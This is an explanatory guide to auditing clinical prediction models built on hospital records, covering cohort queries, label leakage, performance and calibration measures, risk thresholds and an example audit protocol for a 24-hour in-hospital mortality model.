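# Auditing clinical prediction models before deployment: cohorts, label leakage and subgroup performance

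## What an audit of a clinical prediction model checks

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an event, such as death during the stay, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or an unplanned return after discharge. The records come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's database of measurements, orders, notes, diagnoses and bills. Models range from regression equations with a dozen terms to large neural networks, but wards use them in the same way. When the estimated risk passes a chosen level, the software shows an alert or flags the patient's chart, and someone decides whether to act.

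In a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, roughly two-thirds used clinical prediction models (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

An audit searches for the ways a particular model, in a particular use, gives wrong or harmful answers. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, say this requires a change of attitude, from reporting the best performance a system can reach, as developers usually do, to looking for the worst mistake it could make. Models that do well on their developers' records often do worse elsewhere. One example is the sepsis model from Epic, the leading US health record vendor, which lost performance at least partly because outside testers defined sepsis more carefully (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024, *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*).

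### From the health record to the alert

A hypothetical model estimates, 24 hours after admission, a patient's risk of dying before leaving hospital. Its developers first choose a cohort, the set of patients or admissions, selected by stated rules, on which they will train and test the model. Here the rule might be all adults who stayed at least 24 hours. In practice the rule is a database query, which can drop patients without anyone noticing. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a central venous catheter whose name was misspelt in the record system for a period, so a search for the correct spelling missed patients who had one.

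Next the developers set the prediction moment, the point in a patient's care at which the model must produce its estimate. If they do not define it the same way for every patient, the length of the record can reveal the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a common version of this error in sepsis models, in which developers cut the records of patients with sepsis at its onset but keep everyone else's up to discharge. Time since admission then separates the two groups, and so does any event typical of the last days of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator.

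The developers then give each admission an outcome label, which is the recorded value, usually yes or no, that they train the model to predict. Death is easy to label, but sepsis and kidney injury are harder because hospital coders usually enter diagnoses after discharge, miss some and overstate others. The label may therefore reflect billing habits as much as illness.

The audit next checks the predictors, the pieces of information the model takes as input. The record holds a stream of timed events (blood tests, drug doses, pulse readings), which the developers condense into one row per patient, with values such as the latest creatinine and the highest heart rate so far. This can cause label leakage, where the predictors contain information about the outcome that would be unavailable, or that clinicians would already know, at the time of prediction. A minor example is a row for hour 24 that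 includes the result of a blood sample taken at hour 23 but not released by the laboratory until hour 26.

The developers then split the rows into a training set and a test set. If the same patient appears in both, the model can score well by relying on traits specific to that patient. Lasko and colleagues describe this mistake in the first version of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model whose developers split their data by image instead of by patient. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predicted risks fit the labels. The model may also fit chance patterns in the sample that new patients will not share, which is called overfitting. After training, the developers run the model on the test set and calculate its performance, often as a single average that hides large differences between patients.

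They also choose a threshold, the risk at which the alert fires. Many pick the value that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, two measures defined below. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that this choice assumes the two measures matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. The choice also implies that the best threshold is the frequency of the outcome. Where 10% of patients die, that means counting one missed death as heavily as nine false alarms, even if clinicians would weigh them differently.

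Once the model is live, a new laboratory result or a timer triggers a request for a prediction. The record system extracts and prepares the patient's data in the same way as the development data, sends the row to the prediction software and displays the returned risk. Any mismatch between the live and development data degrades the result. Albu and colleagues warn against correcting errors in the training data by hand, even carefully, because nobody will make the same corrections to live data.

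### What the performance measures count

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 patients, of whom 100 died. The model flags 200 patients, and 60 of those are among the dead.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag (760 of 900, or 84%). Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (60 of 200, or 30%), so seven in ten of the alerts a nurse answers are false. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is 82% here, but a model that never flagged anyone would reach 90%.

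Positive predictive value also rises and falls with the frequency of the outcome. On a ward where 5% of patients die instead of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of only 17%.

All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. Pairing each of the 100 patients who died with each of the 900 who survived gives 90,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the patient who died has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity. Its chance level equals the share of patients with the outcome, which is 0.10 in the table and 0.05 on the quieter ward, so AUPRC values are hard to compare between cohorts with different outcome rates. Many writers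 recommend AUPRC over AUROC for rare outcomes, but Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC does not mislead when the outcome is rare and that AUPRC ignores the patients the model correctly did not flag.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom the model assigns a 20% risk, about one in five should die. Ranking measures cannot detect miscalibration, because dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the order of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues show that ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, ranked patients well but underestimated their risk overall. In 894 women from outside its development data, it had an AUROC of 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted risks.

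The checks above don't settle whether using the model does more good than harm, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit accounts for this by taking the proportion of patients who are true positives and subtracting the proportion who are false positives, weighted by the odds of the threshold. If clinicians would act at a risk of 20%, they accept four false alarms for each true one, so the weight is one quarter. With the figures in the table, the net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140 × 0.25 = 0.025. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.125, so the model does better than either at that threshold.

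### MIMIC, the database behind much of the evidence

Hospitals rarely let outsiders study their records, so a large part of what researchers know about faults in these models comes from one public database, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). It covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the current version, which runs from 2008 to 2022 and covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 intensive-care stays. Researchers get access after completing training in human-subjects research and signing a data use agreement.

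MIMIC's data were deliberately left uncleaned, so they include implausible values. The dataset also omits the audit trails that would have shown when staff changed an entry. To protect privacy, each patient's dates are shifted by a random offset. This preserves the intervals within a patient's record, but the true dates are given only as three-year bands, so auditors cannot use MIMIC to test how a model trained on data up to one month performs in the next.

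The choice of cohort alone can change a model's AUPRC. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an earlier version of the dataset, patients died in 2.1% of all hospital admissions and 11.6% of intensive-care stays. A model that predicted hospital death no better than chance would therefore have an AUPRC of about 0.02 across all admissions and 0.12 across intensive-care stays.

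### Why a good score can hide a fault

The training and test sets come from the same table, so any mistake the developers made in building it affects both.

Label leakage can inflate a model's measured performance even when the test set is properly separated from the training data. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict hospital death in MIMIC using only diagnosis codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge. The test set contained no patients from the training data, yet the AUROC was about 0.97. That figure is correct for the dataset, but the models could not achieve it on the ward, where the codes do not exist yet. One warning sign was that the result beat published models that used far more of the record. A milder leak that raised an AUROC from, say, 0.78 to 0.83 would look like a real improvement.

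A cohort error leaves the patients who would expose it out of the data. Suppose developers build a model for heart patients and select them by discharge diagnosis, so that everyone in the training and test sets has heart disease. At the bedside, the model will run on people with chest pain, some of whom have a muscle strain or a blood clot in the lung. The developers cannot use the test set to measure how well the model performs on those patients.

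The test data may already contain evidence that a model fails in one group, but an average over all patients can hide it. Liu and colleagues report an audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% among patients with abnormal bones or joints. If 10 of 1,000 X-rays showed such bones and the software misread five of them, leaving those ten out would lower the overall error rate only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The auditors found the pattern by reviewing the errors case by case and then labelling all the abnormal hips themselves.

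### How an audit differs from validation, peer review and monitoring

Validation measures performance on patients whose data were not used for training. Internal validation draws them from the same population, and external validation takes them from another place, period or setting. An audit uses both, because external validation catches problems that internal validation misses. But a drop in score at a second hospital could come from overfitting, a different definition of the label or a real difference in patients, and the drop alone is not enough to tell which. A leak that arises from the normal way hospitals keep records will also be present at the second hospital. Testing on later data does not rule out leakage either. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticised a published model of new high blood pressure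 for data leakage, even though the model had achieved a very high AUROC on unseen data from the following year.

That model had appeared in a medical journal, but journals don't reliably catch this kind of fault. Reviewers usually judge a manuscript without the data. Ramadan and colleagues examined 100 much-cited prediction studies on MIMIC and found that 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission. Of those 92, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as predictors, which MIMIC's documentation warns against.

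Monitoring starts once clinicians see the alerts, and compares predictions with what then happens. By that time a bad model may already have hurt someone. Monitoring can also miss harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues analyse how a model can keep its discrimination (its ability to rank patients by risk) and its calibration after deployment and still make patients worse off. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and clinicians therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped, the patients do badly and the monitoring figures look excellent. Liu and colleagues want audits both before and after deployment, with the earlier one supplying the baseline error rate. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a performance level below which the hospital switches the model off.

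### Who audits, and what they can see

The developer has the training data, the code and the model's parameters, and can retrain the model if the audit finds problems. A hospital that buys a model usually has none of these, but it has the live patient records, the local patients and staff who know how the ward works. It can also restrict the model to certain patients or refuse it. An outside reviewer depends on what the developer and the hospital provide. Liu and colleagues leave open who should lead the audit, and favour joint audits.

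Liu and colleagues write that commercial constraints rarely allow an auditor to inspect the code and parameters directly (a white-box audit), but they think submitting new cases and reading the outputs (a black-box audit) provides most of the benefit. They also give access to the complete training data a low priority. Their position is persuasive for X-ray software, where the input is the picture, but less so for a model that runs on health records. By submitting cases, an auditor can find wrong predictions but cannot learn whether a predictor named "ventilation" comes from the bedside machine or from a billing code entered a week later. To learn that, the auditor needs documentation of each predictor's source and storage time, meaning when the entry became readable in the record. Liu and colleagues do ask developers for a description of the data and a diagram of its path into the model.

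Most hospitals face the question of access. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals using predictive models in 2025, 74% had models from their record vendor, 68% from another company and 55% from their own staff, and many used several sources. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with such models had checked at least some of them for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after deployment. For all or most of their models, the shares were 71%, 57% and 58%. These figures are self-reported and do not show what a check involved. Responsibility for evaluation most often lay with a dedicated committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Only 41% of hospitals named their IT staff, who are most likely to know when an entry reaches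 the database.

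## Fixing the intended use, the prediction moment and the pass criteria

Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down how the hospital will use the model: who will act on the prediction, what they will do, when and for which patients, and the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed case. Without these answers, nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. Writing them down first also stops anyone from choosing the intended use to fit the results.

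Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, describe how a team at Duke University's hospitals defined the intended use of a model that predicts death during the stay from data recorded before admission. The team worked with clinicians to identify a decision the score might improve, who makes it and when. They then checked that there was room for improvement and that they could measure any improvement. Both checks are easy to skip, but even an accurate alert asking for a senior review adds little if a senior doctor already sees every patient on the first evening.

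The prediction moment needs the same care because it affects how scores can be used and which predictors make sense. Duke's model ran at 5 am on the previous day's admissions, so scores arrived between 5 and 29 hours after admission. That is soon enough to inform a conversation about a patient's wishes, but too late to help an emergency doctor choose a ward. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* presents one model with do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care among its predictors and one without. It suggests using the model without them early in the stay, before such entries exist, and the full model for later discussions about the goals of care.

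### One model, three uses

Brajer and colleagues calculated how Duke's model would perform at different thresholds for a hypothetical 100 admissions a day. Four of these thresholds show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per day | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 5% | 39.9 | 37.8 |
| 5% | 57% | 15% | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 44% | 22% | 4.8 | 3.7 |
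| 20% | 29% | 33% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Suppose an alert at 5% prompts an extra review by a senior doctor. The model misses 43% of the patients who die, but those missed patients still get the care they would have had without it. A hospital with enough senior staff could reasonably accept that.

Now suppose the hospital uses low scores to decide which patients nurses can check less often. The error rates are the same, but each miss reduces care for someone who is going to die. Even at the 1% threshold, 12% of the deaths would be among the patients checked less often, which few clinicians would accept.

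No threshold would make the score safe for allocating intensive-care beds. Brajer and colleagues warn against this use because the model was trained on data from patients who had already received treatment. They cite an earlier pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients had survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and a hospital that allocated beds by that score would have given them low priority.

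Hospitals often attach several actions to one score. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on a general medicine ward in Toronto. A high-risk score triggers a page to the ward's doctors, helps the charge nurse match nurses to patients and puts the patient on a daily list for the palliative care team. The consequences of an error differ between these actions, so an auditor should treat them as three uses and may pass one and fail another.

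### The medical algorithmic audit, step by step

Liu and colleagues adapted their audit from Raji and colleagues' general framework for AI systems. It has five steps: scoping, mapping, collecting documents and data, testing, and reflection.

During scoping, the auditor records the model's intended use (the task, the patients and the users) and its intended impact (what should improve). The developer defines the intended use, but the hospital is better placed to define the intended impact, because two hospitals may install the same software for different reasons. The auditor also lists outcomes so severe that they should never occur.

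Mapping starts with the people and data the audit needs. The auditor then draws the path of the data into the model and the path of the patient through care, including the steps before and after the prediction. For each component the auditor asks how it could fail and what would happen to the patient. Engineers call this a failure modes and effects analysis. The auditor ranks the possible failures by a risk priority number, which combines scores for severity, frequency and how hard the failure is to detect. The hip-fracture auditors scored only severity and frequency, from 1 to 4, because staff would have found most of the failures hard to notice. For a model that predicts death in hospital, part of the list might look like this, with invented scores multiplied together:

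| Component | Possible error | Consequence | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors | They include results released after the prediction moment | The model tests well and fails on the ward | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Cohort query | It drops patients transferred from other hospitals | These patients never get an alert | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Alert | It fires for patients whom staff already expect to die | Reviews add nothing and staff start to ignore alerts | 2 × 4 = 8 |
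| Live data | The laboratory changes a test or its units | Many patients get wrong risks at once | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The problem in the last row occurred with CHARTwatch. During its silent trial, when the model ran on live data but clinicians did not see its output, the hospital changed its test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the developers had to rescale the values.

The auditor uses the ranking to decide what to test first. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for it. They also note that the method has problems with reproducibility and completeness, so a short list of risks is weak evidence that a model is safe.

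Liu and colleagues recommend three methods of testing. The auditor reads through the model's errors looking for common features, measures performance in subgroups chosen from the risk list, and deliberately changes inputs to see how the output responds. With health records, the auditor can delete a blood test or convert its units. In Liu and colleagues' example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the drain, which is used to treat a collapsed lung.

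During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the intended use and choose a remedy, which may be as small as moving the threshold or adding a human check. The framework has no numerical pass mark, so each hospital has to set its own.

### What to request, and what scores alone can show

| Request | What it lets the auditor check | What remains if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per patient, with time and model version | Every performance measure | Nothing, unless the hospital logs the scores itself |
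| Cohort query and code | Who was left out, and how the developers built each row | Comparing the patients who get scores with the hospital's own admissions list |
| Data dictionary, listing each predictor's source and units | Whether live data match the development data | Changing one input at a time in a test system, if the vendor allows it |
| Storage times | Whether each entry was readable at the prediction moment | Checking the hospital's own records for the predictors the vendor names |
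| Description of the training data and earlier evaluations | Missing groups and known failures | Local testing only |

The data dictionary should cover both historical and live data. Even at Duke, where the hospital had built the model itself, field names had changed over the years, and the team had to match old names to new ones.

A hospital that has only a model's scores can link them to its own outcomes to measure discrimination, calibration, alerts per day and performance in subgroups. It can also check when the scores change. If a patient's predicted risk jumps just after a doctor orders palliative care, the model probably uses that order, or something entered with it, as an input. The hospital can't rule out label leakage from scores alone, because a leak may raise scores without a visible jump.

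The scores must be the ones the live system produced at the time. If the vendor recalculates them from today's record, the new scores may draw on entries that staff added later. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, audited an Epic model at Stanford that predicts death within a year. It scored patients daily, but the team could not retrieve past scores and had to use a single day's scores for each clinical setting. Their audit of this model and an in-house one took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. They report that poor demographic data and lack of data access are the most common barriers to routine audits. A hospital that may want an audit later should therefore store every score from the day it installs the software.

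### Why the criteria come before the results

Researchers who have a target score in mind tend to report results that reach it. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUROC values and confidence limits from the abstracts of medical papers. They found too many AUROCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so journals' preference for positive results is unlikely to be the whole explanation. White and colleagues list ways researchers can push a score over a threshold, including dropping patients who are hard to predict, changing the outcome and choosing the random split that gives the best score. Like Van Calster and colleagues, they recommend publishing protocols in advance.

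Fixed cut-offs are easy to check and hard to manipulate, and a hospital that has agreed on a stopping level beforehand will find it easier to switch a model off. But White and colleagues found no scientific basis for AUROC cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC makes a model useful. Van Calster and colleagues also reject minimum sensitivities such as 90%, because reaching one can require very different risk thresholds in different populations. A minimum positive predictive value has a similar weakness. At a sensitivity of 60%, Duke's model had a positive predictive value of 12% in 2014–2015 and 8.5% in 2019. It would have met a 10% minimum the first time and missed it the second, although its AUROC had barely moved (0.87 and 0.86) and the main change was that fewer patients died.

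*RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) offers a full set of numerical criteria. One is that fewer than 5% of patients should switch between flagged and unflagged when their data change but their clinical state does not. Bellibatlu acknowledges that such numbers are based on convention and personal judgement, and that no study links the 5% figure to harm. The choice of cut-off matters, because in a test on synthetic patients the same model failed at 5%, was inconclusive at 7.5% and passed at 10%. The decision rule in *RISED* is more useful than its numbers. A model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the cut-off and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

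Other frameworks are unlikely to fill the gap. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 and found that only 11.4% included validation matched to the intended use. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* accepts a fixed threshold as a fallback where no evidence supports an alternative, but criticises using a single 3% risk threshold for referral across cancers that differ in costs and treatment benefit.

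### Deriving a threshold from the decision

Let H be the harm of acting on a patient who did not need it, and B the benefit of acting on one who did. For a patient with risk p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The threshold for acting is the risk at which the two are equal, p = H / (H + B).

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate a risk threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe complications, which they estimate at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a treated cancer and 5% for unnecessary surgery. The benefit of treating a cancer (B) is then 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of unnecessary surgery (H) is 5, and the threshold, H/(H + B), is 5/85, or about 6%. Raising the threshold to 31% would have misclassified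 the fewest patients but cut sensitivity from 98% to 88%.

Hospitals seldom have cost figures this good. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how many unnecessary interventions they would accept to find one true case, and testing the model across the range of answers. An answer of sixteen gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), again about 6%. The formula assumes a calibrated model. If the predicted risks are half the true risks, an alert set at 6% fires only for patients whose true risk is 12% or more.

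The question also needs careful wording, because the threshold is the minimum predicted risk at which a patient is flagged, while positive predictive value is an average over everyone flagged. At Duke, a 5% threshold gave a positive predictive value of 15%. CHARTwatch's clinicians recommended two false alerts for each true one, a positive predictive value of 33%. The developers aimed for 40% but got 31% in the silent trial and 27% in live use, or 2.7 false alerts for each true one. A protocol should therefore also state how large a shortfall ward staff would tolerate.

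### A protocol for the 24-hour mortality model

A hospital with 20,000 eligible admissions a year wants a model that predicts, 24 hours after admission, whether an adult inpatient will die in hospital. About 2.5% of these patients die in hospital. An alert will prompt a senior review. The hospital's clinicians would accept 19 unneeded reviews for each review of a patient who would die without one, knowing that some of these patients would die even with a review. The strictest clinicians would accept 9 and the most generous 39. These figures are invented, but the protocol would be the same with real ones.

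| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts, and how | The ward's senior doctor sees the patient within two hours and checks the diagnosis, the treatment, the level of monitoring and whether staff know the patient's wishes |
| Excluded uses | Allocating intensive-care beds; reducing care or observation for patients with low scores |
| Cohort | All adults still in hospital 24 hours after the admission order. The auditor repeats the analysis without those then in intensive care or receiving only comfort care |
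| Prediction moment | 24 hours after the admission order, once per admission |
| Outcome label | Death before discharge from the same admission |
| Test data | The latest 12 months, with about 500 deaths and no patients from the training data |
| Threshold | 5%, from 1/(1 + 19); range 2.5% to 10% |
| Pass: usefulness | At 2.5%, 5% and 10%, net benefit exceeds that of reviewing nobody, reviewing everybody and using the ward's existing warning score |
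| Pass: calibration | Among patients with predicted risks of 4% to 6%, between 2.5% and 10% die. The whole 95% interval must lie within these limits; if it crosses one, the result is inconclusive and the hospital collects more data |
| Pass: workload | No more than six alerts a day on average |
| Pass: timing | Every predictor uses only entries with a storage time before hour 24 |
| Other results to report | AUROC, calibration plot, sensitivity and positive predictive value, overall and by age, sex, race, insurance and ward |
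| Changes | The auditor logs each change with its date and reason, and marks any made after seeing results |

The calibration limits come from the range of risk thresholds the clinicians would choose. If the true risk of patients scored near 5% is anywhere between 2.5% and 10%, the alert still fires at a level that some clinicians would have chosen. The workload limit reflects staff time, since six 20-minute reviews a day take two hours.

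Duke's results suggest that a model could meet the usefulness and workload criteria. At a 5% threshold, 1.4 true and 7.7 false alerts per 100 admissions give a net benefit of 0.014 − 0.077 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.010, compared with 0 for reviewing nobody and about −0.026 for reviewing everybody. At 20,000 admissions a year, the same alert rate would require about five reviews a day.

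## Checking which patients are in the data and when the clock starts

The test data contain the patients the developers' query returned, who may differ from the cohort the protocol defines, such as all adults still in hospital 24 hours after the admission order. The auditor has to check whether these are the patients the live model will score, and whether each row describes the patient at the time of prediction or later. The auditor can do most of this with only the query, the database and the times of events.

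### Rerunning the selection query

The auditor first runs the developers' code on the database they used and compares the number of admissions with the number they reported. A small difference may come from records that staff have since corrected. A large one suggests that the developers used different code or removed patients by hand.

The auditor then goes back to all admissions in the study period and applies the selection rules one at a time. After each rule, the auditor counts the remaining patients, admissions and outcomes, and records the average age and severity of illness, the share of each sex and race, and the outcome rate. A patient who breaks two rules is counted only under the one applied first, so it helps to also count how many patients each rule would remove on its own. Finally, the auditor picks a few past days, lists everyone who was in hospital at the prediction moment,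 and looks for each of them in the cohort. If someone is missing and no rule explains why, the query has a fault.

Albu and colleagues list more than 40 problems in preparing hospital data, twelve of which concern the cohort. The checks below follow their recommendations.

| Problem | Check or remedy |
|---|---|
| Two systems' identifiers link the wrong patients | Compare dates of birth across the linked records |
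| Two systems hold different details for one patient | Use the details from the system in which the model will run |
| Test patients and "ghost" admissions from an old system | Ask the data engineers for the known identifiers and remove them |
| One admission appears twice under different identifiers | Search for duplicate rows |
| Blood tests from a clinic visit just before admission are missing | Extract outpatient and day-care visits too, then decide whether they help |
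| Wards record the same device or condition differently | Extract all admissions and apply the rule later, together with clinicians |
| Past illnesses are missing because the data start too late | Extract three to five earlier years, or compare with an outside source |
| Exclusions leave too few patients for estimating missing values | Estimate the values before excluding anyone |
| Part of a stay disappears when the patient changes ward | Extract the whole admission from every system |
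| Date filters in a large query cut periods of risk wrongly | Extract full admissions and define the periods afterwards |
| Gaps in charting split one period on a ventilator into several | Count periods per patient, their length and the gaps between them |
| A rule uses facts from after the prediction moment | Compare the time of each fact with the prediction moment |

Several of these remedies amount to extracting every admission and excluding patients later, where more people can see the effect. When an ethics committee does not allow this, the engineers who write the extraction query need to work with clinicians, because researchers who receive only the filtered data can seldom tell who is missing.

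Counts also cannot show whether the query picked the right people. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, using a pneumonia study for which they had a gold standard. A simple automated approach came close to the gold standard, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the cohort's mortality. Narrowing the cohort improved the result, though they warn that a much narrower cohort may have its own hard-to-estimate biases. An auditor should therefore read a random sample of charts from both included and excluded patients. If none of 60 randomly chosen excluded patients was excluded by mistake, the share of wrong exclusions is probably below 5%.

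### How one exclusion can change a cohort

*Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents a free Python program that draws a flow diagram of patient exclusions and measures how the makeup of the cohort changes at each step. Its example is a hypothetical study of whether a raised troponin predicts death in patients with sepsis, using data from eICU, a database covering intensive care at more than 200 US hospitals.

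| | All patients | Without known heart disease | With sepsis | With a troponin result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 |
| Mean age | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| White | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Mean severity score (APACHE IV) | 57.3 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 76.3 |

The jump in severity at the third column is expected, since that step selects patients with sepsis. The last step is worrying because it removed 94% of the remaining patients, and those left were older, sicker and more often white. This fits with doctors ordering troponin mainly for people who are very ill or who they think have heart trouble. Developers who built a sepsis model on these 1,094 patients would have no evidence about how it works in the other 94%.

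To compare characteristics measured in different units, Equiflow calculates a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of the values:

SMD = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means before and after the exclusion, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For age at the troponin step, the standard deviations are 15.5 and 13.2 years, so the SMD is 4.5/14.4, or 0.31 (ignoring the sign). Ellen and colleagues suggest looking more closely at any SMD above 0.1. They borrowed that threshold from methods for comparing treatments and say the same SMD can matter more in one study than in another.

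Auditors who use the program still need to check the totals. In the published results, the numbers of men and women after the first exclusion add up to 122,219, which is 4,730 more than the number of patients. The team also did not track the death rate in this example, but an auditor should, because a change in the outcome rate alters positive predictive value and can worsen calibration.

A small SMD can be falsely reassuring when an exclusion removes few patients. In a second example, Ellen and colleagues started with each patient's first intensive-care stay in MIMIC-IV, 65,366 in total. They then removed 4,006 patients who had no creatinine result or stayed less than 12 hours. Mortality in intensive care fell from 7.5% to 6.7%, with an SMD of only 0.03. But the counts imply that about 740 of the removed patients died, or 18%, nearly three times the rate among the patients who were kept.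 The SMD was small because the removed patients made up only 6% of the cohort, too few to change the average much.

The auditor should therefore compare the removed patients with the kept ones, as well as the cohort before and after the removals. This requires keeping the removed rows. Moore's *Package 'cohortflow'* describes an R tool that applies the rules in order and returns the excluded rows.

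Rules that require a minimum amount of data deserve particular suspicion because they favour sick patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics, grouped by the score anaesthetists use for general health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in the healthiest class, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many.

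There is a case for requiring a minimum amount of data in each patient's record. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* argues that a substantial fraction of patients have records too thin for research, and accepts that excluding them over-selects less healthy patients. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of what causes a disease, where a gap in the record might be mistaken for good health. But a hospital model will score patients with two blood tests as well as those with forty. Developers can keep the thin records and report how the model performs on them, or the hospital can switch the model off for those patients.

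### Sixty-four versions of one cohort

Two careful teams can write different queries from the same protocol. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria* (2026) tested how much this matters for models that predict hospital death in adults with COVID-19. The models used predictors from the first 48 hours in hospital, with data from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, which pools records from more than 70 US institutions.

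The researchers varied four decisions, each with two defensible options. They identified COVID-19 by a laboratory test or by diagnosis codes, and found hospital stays by a text search or by the database's own variable. They allowed the positive test to come up to 7 or up to 10 days before admission, and they either dropped or kept records without an exact admission time. This gave 16 cohorts. They also varied whether to drop records without a provider identifier and whether to drop those without a location identifier, which brought the total to 64. They trained three types of model on each cohort and tested them across the cohorts.

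| Model | AUROC range, 16 cohorts | AUROC range, 64 cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70–0.77 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.70–0.84 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.63–0.86 | 0.59–0.78 |

The decision about exact admission times had the most influence among the 16 cohorts. A plausible reason is that, without a clock time, the first two days run from midnight to midnight. If they cover the admission date and the next day, a patient admitted at 1 am contributes 47 hours of data and a patient admitted at 11 pm contributes 25. In the larger set of 64 cohorts, the provider identifier also mattered. Across that set, gradient boosting scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in white patients and between 0.50 and 0.97 in Asian patients, although small numbers may explain part of that spread.

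These figures are stronger evidence that cohort choices matter than of how much they matter. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its ranges combine the effect of the cohort with the effect of training on one cohort and testing on another. The figures are also inconsistent, because the 64 cohorts should include the original 16, so the highest AUROC should not fall, yet for gradient boosting it falls from 0.86 to 0.78. The researchers say they have not established which cohort definition is best.

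An auditor can apply the idea on a smaller scale by reversing the two or three most debatable rules, one at a time, and repeating the evaluation after each change. If the model passes under one reasonable definition and fails under another, the written audit should report both results.

### Rules that use the future

Albu and colleagues say that developers should never include or exclude patients based on something nobody knew at the time of prediction. Their example is a model that makes predictions during the hospital stay but whose developers excluded everyone who died.

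Developers have innocent reasons for most of these rules. They require a 48-hour stay to get enough data, survival to day 30 to get complete follow-up, or a full set of tests to avoid missing values. But on the ward, the model will also score patients who don't meet these requirements.

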